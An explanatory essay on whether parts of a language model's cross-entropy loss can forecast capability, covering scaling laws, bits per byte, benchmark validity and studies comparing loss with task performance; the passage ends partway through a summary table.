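# Can predictable parts of the training loss measure what a language model is able to do?

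## The cross-entropy loss and its scaling laws

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the text that actually came next. As developers enlarge their models and training data, the loss falls so regularly that they can often forecast it before a training run starts.

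But people mostly want to forecast capability, meaning what a model can do on a stated class of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, under stated conditions of prompting and further training. Capability has improved much less regularly than the loss. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey of open research problems, treats this as a source of risk, because predictable returns make it easy to keep scaling while unpredictable capabilities make it hard to know what hazards the next model will bring. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues for regulation partly on the same grounds, since a developer may neither expect nor notice a dangerous capability. Researchers are therefore interested in splitting the loss into parts, hoping to find one that is as predictable as the whole and more closely related to what models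 can do.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Most language models read text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a word of its training text came to about 1.4 tokens on average. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens before each position and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

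The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability 1, the loss is zero, and as the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit. For a text of n tokens the cross-entropy loss is the average:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token i, given all tokens before it)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits). The loss on the text is their mean, 0.7675 nats. The second token contributes 60% of the total, so an average loss can come mostly from a few tokens.

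Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example, it is 2.15. A model that spread its probability evenly over 2.15 tokens at every step would have the same loss. Perplexity and loss carry the same information, and for a given text both depend only on the probability of the whole text, which here is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1.

These probabilities also depend on a positive number called the temperature. The network computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, one divides them by the temperature, takes exponentials, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the usual setting for measuring loss. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and at temperature 2 they become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. Changing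 the temperature never changes the order of the candidates, but it does change the loss. If the third token is the correct one, the loss is 1.609 nats at temperature 1, 2.251 at temperature 0.5 and 1.337 at temperature 2.

### Entropy and KL divergence

No model could reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the same opening words can continue in more than one way. Shannon entropy measures this unpredictability. If the possible next tokens have true probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p · ln p. For example, if one token follows a context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, the entropy is 0.611 nats. This is the lowest average loss a model can achieve in that context, and it does so by assigning the two tokens probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3.

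If a model assigns probabilities q that differ from the true probabilities p, its average loss exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q). If q is 0.5 for both words, the average loss is 0.693 and the divergence is 0.082. If q is 0.9 for the more common word and 0.1 for the rarer one, the average loss is 0.765 and the divergence is 0.154. The second model correctly identifies the more common word, but its average loss is higher because it gives a probability of only 0.1 to a word that occurs 30% of the time.

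*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that the expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy term is a property of the text, so changing the model does not affect it. Giving the model a longer context can lower it, however, because *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that conditioning on more text never increases entropy.

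### Bits per byte

The loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so it can't be used to compare models with different tokenizers. The three-token text above has a total loss of 2.30 nats, or about 0.77 nats per token. If the text is 12 bytes long (an unaccented English letter takes one byte), a second model's tokenizer might split the same 12 bytes into six tokens, with a mean loss of 0.5 nats. The second model has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss of 3.0 nats, because it gave the text a probability of 0.05 and the first model gave it 0.1.

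The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes, which belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2)

The first model gets 0.28 bits per byte and the second gets 0.36, so the ranking is now correct. For comparison, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports results on real text for two strong, large Chinese models, with 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base in tests with 512-byte contexts.

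*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Its example is an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. The model's loss per token is ln V on any text, so a smaller vocabulary gives a lower loss. Converting to bits per byte does not remove the effect of vocabulary size, because a larger vocabulary raises the loss per token by a different factor than it lowers the number of tokens per byte. The score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Bits per byte still correctly shows which model gave the text more probability, but part of that difference can come from the tokenizer, so the cleanest comparisons of loss are between models that share one.

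### The power law and the bend

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives some quantity as a function of model size, amount of training data or compute (the amount of arithmetic done in training). The best-known examples come from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. Their models had as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding parameters that turn tokens into vectors, and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of size, data and compute when the other two were not the bottleneck, with exponents of about 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. At a given size, the network's depth and width hardly affected the loss. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which were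 not in the training data, fell in parallel with the loss on the web text that was.

A pure power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and straight lines invite extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of bending in their data, but they noted that the trends had to level off at some point, since language has non-zero entropy. A form that allows for this has an offset:

L(x) = E + k · x^(−a)

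Here x is the scale, k and a are positive constants, and E is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches. The table below uses invented values, E = 0.1, k = 6.4 and a = 0.301, so that every tenfold increase in scale halves the second term. E is much larger in fits to real language models.

| Scale x | k · x^(−a) | Loss L(x) | Loss as a multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.5 | |
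| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes only if the last column is constant. It is nearly constant over the first four rows, and a little noise would hide the difference. A line through the first and fourth points, extended to the last row, predicts a loss of 0.064, which is below the floor of 0.1. The true value is 0.15. The second term is an exact power law throughout, and the curve bends only because the floor is added to it.

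The offset matters for real data too. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted six models from Pythia, a family of openly released models of different sizes, with and without an offset. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit's error almost ten times larger.

The offset entered common use with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a law with an offset, a term that shrinks as model size grows, and a term that shrinks as data grows. They interpreted the offset as the entropy of natural text. (The fitted constants, and how far to trust that interpretation, are covered in the discussion of the unavoidable part of the loss.) They concluded that a developer with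 a growing compute budget should increase model size and data in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the increase into model size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as the earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla had the lower loss on every subset of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other groups have since replicated the rule of roughly equal proportions.

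Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments. The earlier study used one schedule length for all runs, which made short training look worse than it is. Barkeshli and colleagues found that they could reproduce much of the disagreement in tiny two-layer models just by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters. Such choices affect the exponents more than they affect the regularity itself.

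The same researchers also trained small transformers on random walks over a random graph. These sequences have no grammar, facts or power-law structure, yet the loss followed power laws about as cleanly as on natural language, and in some cases more cleanly. I think this is a serious reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a smooth loss curve.

A regular fall in loss shows that a model is fitting its data better, but the data need not contain anything we would call a skill.

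### Why accuracy can stand still

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Accuracy is the share of tasks that the model gets right. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, each question with four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. A common way to score a question is to compute the probability that the model assigns to each option and count the answer as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

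Accuracy therefore depends only on how the options compare with each other, while the loss also depends on how much probability the model gives to tokens that aren't options. Suppose the correct answer is C, and a weak model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.95 going to other tokens. A better model gives them 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The loss on the correct answer drops from 4.61 to 1.61 nats, but both models choose A, which is wrong. The better model has learned that a letter from A to D comes next, but it hasn't learned anything about the question.

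Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a multiple-choice answer into three terms. The first depends on how much probability the model gives to the listed options in total, the second on how much of that probability goes to the correct option, and the third on the exact string in which the answer is written. Accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options. Their untrained models scored 22.95% on MMLU at every vocabulary size, while bits per byte on the correct labels ranged from 4.34 to 10.00.

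In trained models, too, the loss can fall without accuracy rising. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested Pythia and OPT, another family of open models. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the loss on MMLU mathematics questions fell by 31% while accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. If the loss is on the correct answer, as his formula suggests, a lower loss means that the correct answer gained probability, and the models may simply have learned the format. The result therefore does not support Marín's conclusion that the models learn to give wrong answers confidently. The test also used only 250 questions and old models. Gopher and Chinchilla scored 60.0% and 67.6% on MMLU as a whole, so the plateau is not a general limit for language models.

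Accuracy on a task can fall while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a Pythia model with 160 million parameters during training. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to", where the model has to prefer the name that has appeared only once. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.734 to 2.677 nats, never rising from one measured checkpoint to the next. Over the same steps, accuracy at choosing between the two names dropped below the 50% expected by chance and then recovered. Chinchilla also has a lower loss than Gopher but did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

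The loss is still related to capability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), mean accuracy over five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against the loss on held-out text, across models of different sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. But a benchmark average is a poor measure of any particular skill, and the total loss is an average over everything in the text, most of which has little to do with that skill. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) claims that only one of three terms in the loss follows a power law. Can part of the loss scale as regularly as the whole and also indicate what a model is able to do?

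## What must hold for a part of the loss to measure capability

### Three ways to get a component

A component is a quantity derived from the loss in the hope that it will be more useful than the loss itself. There are three ways to derive one. An exact split divides the loss into terms that add up to it, such as the entropy of the text and the KL divergence. A selective average covers only some tokens, such as the digits in worked arithmetic. A weighted average covers all the tokens but counts some more than others.

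The three-token text from earlier had losses of 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223 nats, with a mean of 0.768. The average over the last two tokens alone is 0.805. If the middle token counts double, the weighted average is 0.922. Selecting tokens also splits the mean exactly, because two thirds of 0.805 plus one third of 0.693 is 0.768.

If the weights come from the model itself, the weighted loss can fall when the model gets worse. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combines ten per-token quantities with eight weighting schemes to get 80 candidate measures. One scheme weights each token by the probability that the model gave it. If the model's probability for the middle token of the three-token text drops from 0.25 to 0.01, the ordinary loss rises from 0.77 to 1.84. But the weighted loss falls from 0.562 to 0.436, because the badly predicted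 token now has very little weight.

### Exact splits are cheap

An exact split can look more rigorous than a weighted average, since its terms account for the whole loss. But anyone can produce one. For any quantity X at all,

L = X + (L − X)

Showing that one part of the loss follows a power law more closely than the total isn't enough to show that it measures capability. For example, suppose we split the loss into X = 5 · N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, and a remainder. For a model with one billion parameters and a loss of 2.4 nats, X is 0.629 and the remainder is 1.771. For a model with ten billion parameters and a loss of 2.2 nats, X is 0.5 and the remainder is 1.7. The two terms add up to the loss and X follows a power law exactly, but X contains no information about either model except its size.

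A split of the loss needs justification beyond its algebra. One justification is that a term means something by itself, as the entropy of the text does. Another is that some operation changes one term without changing the others. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* defends its rank-based term this way, since changing the temperature changes a model's probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens. The best justification would be that a term predicts something about models that the total loss doesn't, which only measurements can show.

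### What a capability is

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* contrasts predictable overall performance with unpredictable specific capabilities. It notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability and offers three conceptions.

Under the domain conception, a model has a capability if it behaves approximately like some desired function, such as addition, on all the inputs in a given set. GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an improbable number such as 83 than when it was a probable one such as 100, so the claim that it can count is too vague to test without a specified set of inputs.

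The internal computations conception defines a capability as a mechanism inside the network, whether or not the model ever uses it. The latent factors conception, which comes from psychology, defines capabilities as hidden variables that explain why some models do better than others across many tests.

The earlier working definition, which specifies a class of tasks, comes closest to the domain conception. That conception also suits components of the loss, because one can average the loss over text chosen from the domain. This average will not reveal mechanisms that stay inactive on that text, even if a little more training would activate them.

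### Five premises

To get from "this component scales smoothly" to "this component measures capability", one needs some or all of the following:

1. The component follows a scaling law, and continues to follow it at scales beyond those of the fitted models.
2. Capability is a function of the component, so that two models with the same value are equally capable.
3. That function is the same for all the models one compares.
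4. The function survives better prompting, repeated sampling and further training.
5. It survives people optimizing for the component.

Extrapolation is hard even for the total loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. The outcome depended above all on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training. With only four configurations at each size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. A part of the loss needs its own test of this kind, because a smooth total can be the sum of two irregular terms whose deviations cancel.

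The second premise is easy to satisfy by accident. In a family of models that differ only in size, any two quantities that improve steadily with size are functions of each other. One could predict a model's accuracy from its number of parameters, or even from its size on disk. If all the models come from one such family, a close relationship between accuracy and a component of the loss is therefore weak evidence that the component measures capability. A better test has to include models that differ in something other than size.

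Whether the same function relates loss to capability seems to depend on which models are compared. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work that found loss and capability changed together across sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data (the text used in the main stage of training) stayed fixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also found a single curve in its own set-up. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports architectures that had lower training loss but slightly worse results on tasks. And when Patel and colleagues compared 18 models from six families, the loss on web text ranked them poorly.

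The fourth premise matters because capability is not fixed when pretraining ends. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists ways people have got more out of finished models: fine-tuning (further training on data for a particular task), asking for step-by-step reasoning, access to tools such as a search engine, automated searches for better prompts, and programs built around the model. *Foundational Challenges* describes a model that could add and learned to multiply from a prompt that explained the method in detail. That prompt would not change the loss measured on the original model. A measure of capability must therefore either be limited to stated conditions or allow for what people may discover later.

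Optimizing for a lower loss can stop it from tracking capability, even if nobody intends to cheat. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. In three of the five groups of models, some with a lower pretraining loss did worse on downstream tasks, the tasks people care about after pretraining. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss would therefore not always have produced the best model. Developers can also game a measure deliberately. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted a popular leaderboard. Developers could do the same with a component of the loss if it affected their reputation.

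### Which uses need which premises

Few uses need all five premises in full.

| Premise | Forecasting one's own next model | Ranking models of different developers | Setting a safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaling law holds beyond the fitted range | Yes | No, the models already exist | Only if the threshold must work before training |
| Capability is a function of the component | Yes | Yes, though the right order is enough | Yes |
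| The function is the same for all models compared | Only across sizes, within one training recipe | Yes | Yes, including for future models |
| It survives prompting, sampling and further training | Only for the developer's own methods | Yes, if the ranking is of models as people use them | Yes, for anybody's methods |
| It survives optimization | Partly, since developers tune their models on it | Yes, if developers know about the ranking | Yes |

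Forecasting one's own next model is the least demanding use, because the developer can keep the data, the architecture and the later training the same as the model grows. If the developer changes any of these, the forecast is no longer reliable, because the function relating loss to capability may also have changed.

A safety threshold is much more demanding than a ranking. It assumes that models on one side of the line lack some dangerous capability, but *Foundational Challenges* notes that prompting and fine-tuning can reveal a capability and cannot rigorously establish that it is absent. Unlike in a ranking, a developer near the threshold may also want the model to look weak, which is easy to achieve by changing the temperature. In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first is correct, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the loss from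 0.693 to 0.878 nats without changing the model's top choice. A regulator who relied on the loss would have to fix the temperature and check for other ways of inflating the loss.

### Two test cases

Thousands of files of computer code open with the same software licence. Models soon learn this text almost by heart, so the loss on it should fall smoothly towards zero and be very predictable. Yet two models could both reach 0.01 nats per token on licences and differ in mathematical ability because only one of them trained on any mathematics. Within one family of models of increasing size, licence loss might still track mathematics scores closely, because both improve with size. This is the accident described above, and it makes licence loss look like a measure of mathematical ability.

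By contrast, success on a single hard problem, such as one from a mathematics olympiad, is direct evidence of a narrow capability, but it is very hard to extrapolate. A model that solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. A model ten times as likely to solve it still has a 90% chance of failing them all. A developer who tested a series of such models would probably record only zeros and have no curve to fit. Averaging over many problems helps but doesn't fully solve this. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

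Patel and colleagues describe much the same trade-off between generic loss, which is smooth but not specific to any task, and direct testing, which is specific but expensive and often uninformative early in training. They tried to get a measure that is both smooth and task-specific by testing how well a model predicts the tokens of an expert's written solution. Their best combination of measures ranked the 18 models on six hard benchmarks with a mean rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave a correlation of 0.36. However, they fitted the combination to benchmark scores from other tasks, and many of the measures in it are not losses, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five. The result therefore shows that next-token predictions contain useful information about capability,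 but not that one part of the loss measures it.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as openness to experience, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several aspects of construct validity for language models. A test has face validity if it looks right at first sight, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Loss on licences has neither kind of validity as a measure of mathematics.

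Convergent validity requires that scores on tests of the same construct correlate, and discriminant validity requires that they correlate less with scores on tests of other constructs. Kearns explains that if a model's score on one mathematics test predicts its score on another no better than it predicts its score on history trivia, we have no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

Scale makes this second requirement hard to meet. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could explain. Parameter count leaves out the amount of training data, so the drop probably understates the effect of scale. He argues that when researchers extract hidden "capabilities" from benchmark scores, the main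 one is often a stand-in for size. A component of the loss could easily have the same problem, since the loss also falls as models get larger.

Benchmarks are not a firm standard for checking a component of the loss, either. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as strongly as they agreed with each other. A benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted agreement better than the concept it was meant to measure. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias, which includes questions like whether Maria or John is strong when the reader knows only that both go to the gym. A model that reasons badly can fail this without being biased,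 and rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which might explain some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge.

These findings suggest that a component of the loss should have to pass a stricter test than correlating highly with some benchmark. Among models trained with several recipes but with about the same total loss, the component computed on mathematical text should predict mathematics scores, and predict them better than it predicts history scores. The mathematics tests should come in more than one format. Otherwise, a component computed on answer letters might correlate with a multiple-choice test only because they share that format. Licence loss would almost certainly fail this stricter test, even if it had tracked mathematics scores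 perfectly within one family of models.

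## How well the total loss predicts capability

A component of the loss should be compared with the total loss, which already predicts capability well in some settings. Several studies trained many models on the same text and found that models with equal loss did about equally well on tasks. If that were true everywhere, a component could not improve the prediction. Other studies found models with an equal or lower loss that did worse, but those studies changed different parts of the training recipe.

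### One curve for several model sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The models shared a tokenizer and a training mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese, and their architecture was almost the same as that of the open LLaMA models. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on six English and six Chinese benchmarks. These covered tasks ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to exam questions and mathematical word problems.

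On each benchmark, the points from all three models fell on the same curve when performance was plotted against training loss. A large model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens than a small one, but at that loss the two performed about equally well.

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run differs somewhat from a finished model because the learning rate is still high. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, training each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule. The finished models again fell largely on shared curves of performance against loss.

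Across the checkpoints of the three large models, the rank correlation between loss and performance was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and −0.804 on MMLU, where it was weakest. (It is negative because a lower loss goes with better performance.) But a rank correlation can be close to −1 even when loss does not determine capability. Suppose two models both pass through losses of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2. The first scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and the second scores five points higher at every loss, with 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65%. The rank correlation over all ten points is still −0.985. The overlap of the curves is better evidence, but Du and colleagues show it only in plots and do not measure the remaining gaps between model sizes.

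Du and colleagues also read the losses and scores of four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, off published graphs. On six tasks, most of the points followed the same trend, but the largest model scored lower than the smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused this, but they had no checkpoints to test. The result shows that loss and scores also follow a curve within a second family of models, but not whether both families share the same curve. Du and colleagues warn that losses measured on different training corpora are not directly comparable.

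### Thresholds in the loss

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on them.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Du and colleagues use loss instead of size, so an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and those with higher loss don't. This definition covers small models that overtake larger ones because they trained on more text.

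Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it might hide gradual progress before the threshold. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance level until the loss approached 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, improved earlier. But it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had become less confident in their guesses without learning which answers were right.

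A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in model size. With the amount of data fixed and the loss following E + k · N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters, the loss reaches a threshold T at

N = (k / (T − E))^(1/a)

In an invented example with E = 1.7 and a = 0.3, a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.8 above the floor. To reach a threshold of 2.2, the excess must fall to 0.5, which takes 4.8 billion parameters. A threshold of 2.1 would take 10.1 billion, so an error of 0.1 nats in the threshold more than doubles the forecast size.

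A developer whose models all have losses above the threshold of 2.2 also can't tell from their flat MMLU scores at what loss performance will start to improve. The next model's loss may be easy to forecast, but the forecast can be used to predict its MMLU score only if someone has already measured performance at that loss.

### Smaller models with more varied recipes

Du and colleagues trained models that differed mainly in size and number of training tokens. Lourie and colleagues varied much more but kept the training text fixed. Their method for comparing architectures assumes that models with equal loss are equally capable, which they call the "perplexity–capability correspondence". They checked this assumption on their own models, which had 4 to 268 million parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text.

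Lourie and colleagues drew the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings at random for each run. In some experiments they also randomized the number of layers and other features of the network's shape. On each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models fell along a single, somewhat noisy curve. The models did the same when the researchers compared two places to put the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a transformer.

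The curves had very different shapes, and Lourie and colleagues note that they do not always rise as the loss falls. Equal loss can therefore mean equal capability even on a task where lower loss means worse performance. This is enough for their purpose, because an architecture that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every point on the curve with less compute, whatever its shape.

The evidence again consists of plots, and only the benchmarks that small models can partly solve, such as the easy science questions of ARC-Easy, test the claim. MMLU is one of the six benchmarks, but in the experiments of Du and colleagues even models with 6 billion parameters were still close to guessing on it. The models here have at most 268 million parameters, so they are very likely guessing too, and models that guess have the same accuracy whatever their losses are.

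*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tested models with 14 to 600 million parameters that all drew on one corpus, Dolma-3. Some trained on their share of the corpus once, and others trained on it up to 64 times. A third group also trained on paraphrases that a separate language model had written as questions, tables and FAQs. Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks followed a single curve, as did the average accuracy in the earlier comparison, which could have hidden differences between tasks.

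Models this small solve almost none of the problems in GSM8K or in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, so the researchers instead measured the models' loss on the reference answers, in bits per byte. This loss also followed a single curve when plotted against the loss on held-out text. Held-out text is essential here because a model trained on the same documents 64 times can lower its training loss by memorizing them.

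The paper concludes that validation loss predicts downstream capability independently of the training setting. This goes beyond the evidence, which covers only two ways of reusing one corpus. The paraphrases do show that a moderate change in the style of the training text can leave the relationship between loss and capability unchanged, at least when the content comes from the same documents.

### A change of data moves the curve

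Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which parts of the training recipe affect loss-to-loss scaling laws. These laws relate a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another, or on a downstream task. If all models trained with some recipe lie on one line, the second loss can be predicted from the first alone.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the pretraining data determines the line relating one loss to another. Model size, optimization settings and the tokenizer generally had little effect. Replacing a transformer such as Llama with Mamba also had little effect, although Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a compact running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The researchers advise developers to choose their data for performance on tasks and everything else for efficiency. Their laws relate losses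 only to other losses, so they don't show how a lower loss on a task turns into more correct answers.

Data could have this effect because the total loss averages over different kinds of text. Suppose the test text is half news and half mathematics. A model trained mostly on news has a loss of 2.2 on the news and 2.8 on the mathematics. A second model, trained on more mathematics, has a loss of 2.6 on the news and 2.4 on the mathematics. Both have a total loss of 2.5, but the second is much better at predicting mathematics. Du and colleagues suggest measuring models on the same public text, which makes their losses comparable, but the total loss still does not reveal this difference.

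This would help explain why loss on web text ranked models from different families so poorly in the comparison by Patel and colleagues. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with low perplexity did not always perform well when prompted if the pretraining corpus varied.

### Lower loss with worse results

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), by Hong Liu and others, studied how model size and the training algorithm affect results after fine-tuning when the pretraining loss is the same. Du and colleagues object that the paper's theory applies only to models close to the lowest loss they could reach, and that large language models usually stop training long before that point. Their own study also measured performance from prompts, without fine-tuning.

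The problem has since appeared in chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on SMILES strings, which represent a molecule as a line of symbols for atoms and bonds. The models were trained to predict hidden tokens in a string from the symbols on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. The loss is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens.

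Sagawa and Kojima then tested the models on 36 tasks that involve predicting a property of a molecule, such as its activity against HIV or one of its quantum-mechanical energies. They used both fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on each task, and linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a linear layer on its output.

The pretraining loss fell whenever they used a larger model, more data or longer training, but the results on the tasks depended on which of these they changed:

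- Larger models, from 0.06 to 204 million parameters, mostly did better.
- For a model with 4.87 million parameters, going from 0.7 to 2.7 billion training tokens usually helped, but going on to 5.3 billion brought little and sometimes did harm.
- When the same model trained for longer on 42.4 billion tokens, its results after fine-tuning soon stopped improving, and its results with the linear probe tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower loss went with a worse probe result.

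In the last experiment, task performance peaked during the first of the model's four passes through the data. The training text never changed, so different data cannot explain the later decline.

A single curve relating loss to capability is hard to fit to these results, even if the curve can rise and then fall. Smaller models that had finished training and early checkpoints of the 4.87-million-parameter model both have a higher loss than that model's final version. But the smaller models tended to do worse with the probe than the final version, while the early checkpoints did better.

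Sagawa and Kojima also measured the loss on the molecules used in the tasks, and it fell steadily too. A component that averaged the loss over only those molecules would therefore not have shown the decline in task performance. They tried two other predictors, and neither was reliable. One was the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters, which Liu and others had proposed. The other compared the direction of pretraining updates with the direction each task required.

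There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to large language models. The answers to the tasks are properties that the strings do not contain, whereas the answer to an exam question is text that a language model can predict. The model had 4.87 million parameters and was trained on 42.4 billion tokens in one pass, or about 8,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. This may be close to the situation that Liu's theory describes, in which the loss has little further to fall. The learning rate also stayed constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers of most language models gradually reduce it at the end of training. Still, the experiment shows that keeping the data fixed does not guarantee a single curve.

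### When equal loss means equal capability

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once one looks at what each study kept constant.

| What changes between the models | What happens to the curve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size and number of training tokens | It stays the same for prompted language models | Du and colleagues; Lourie and colleagues |
| Repeating or paraphrasing one corpus | It stays the same if the loss is on held-out text | *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* |
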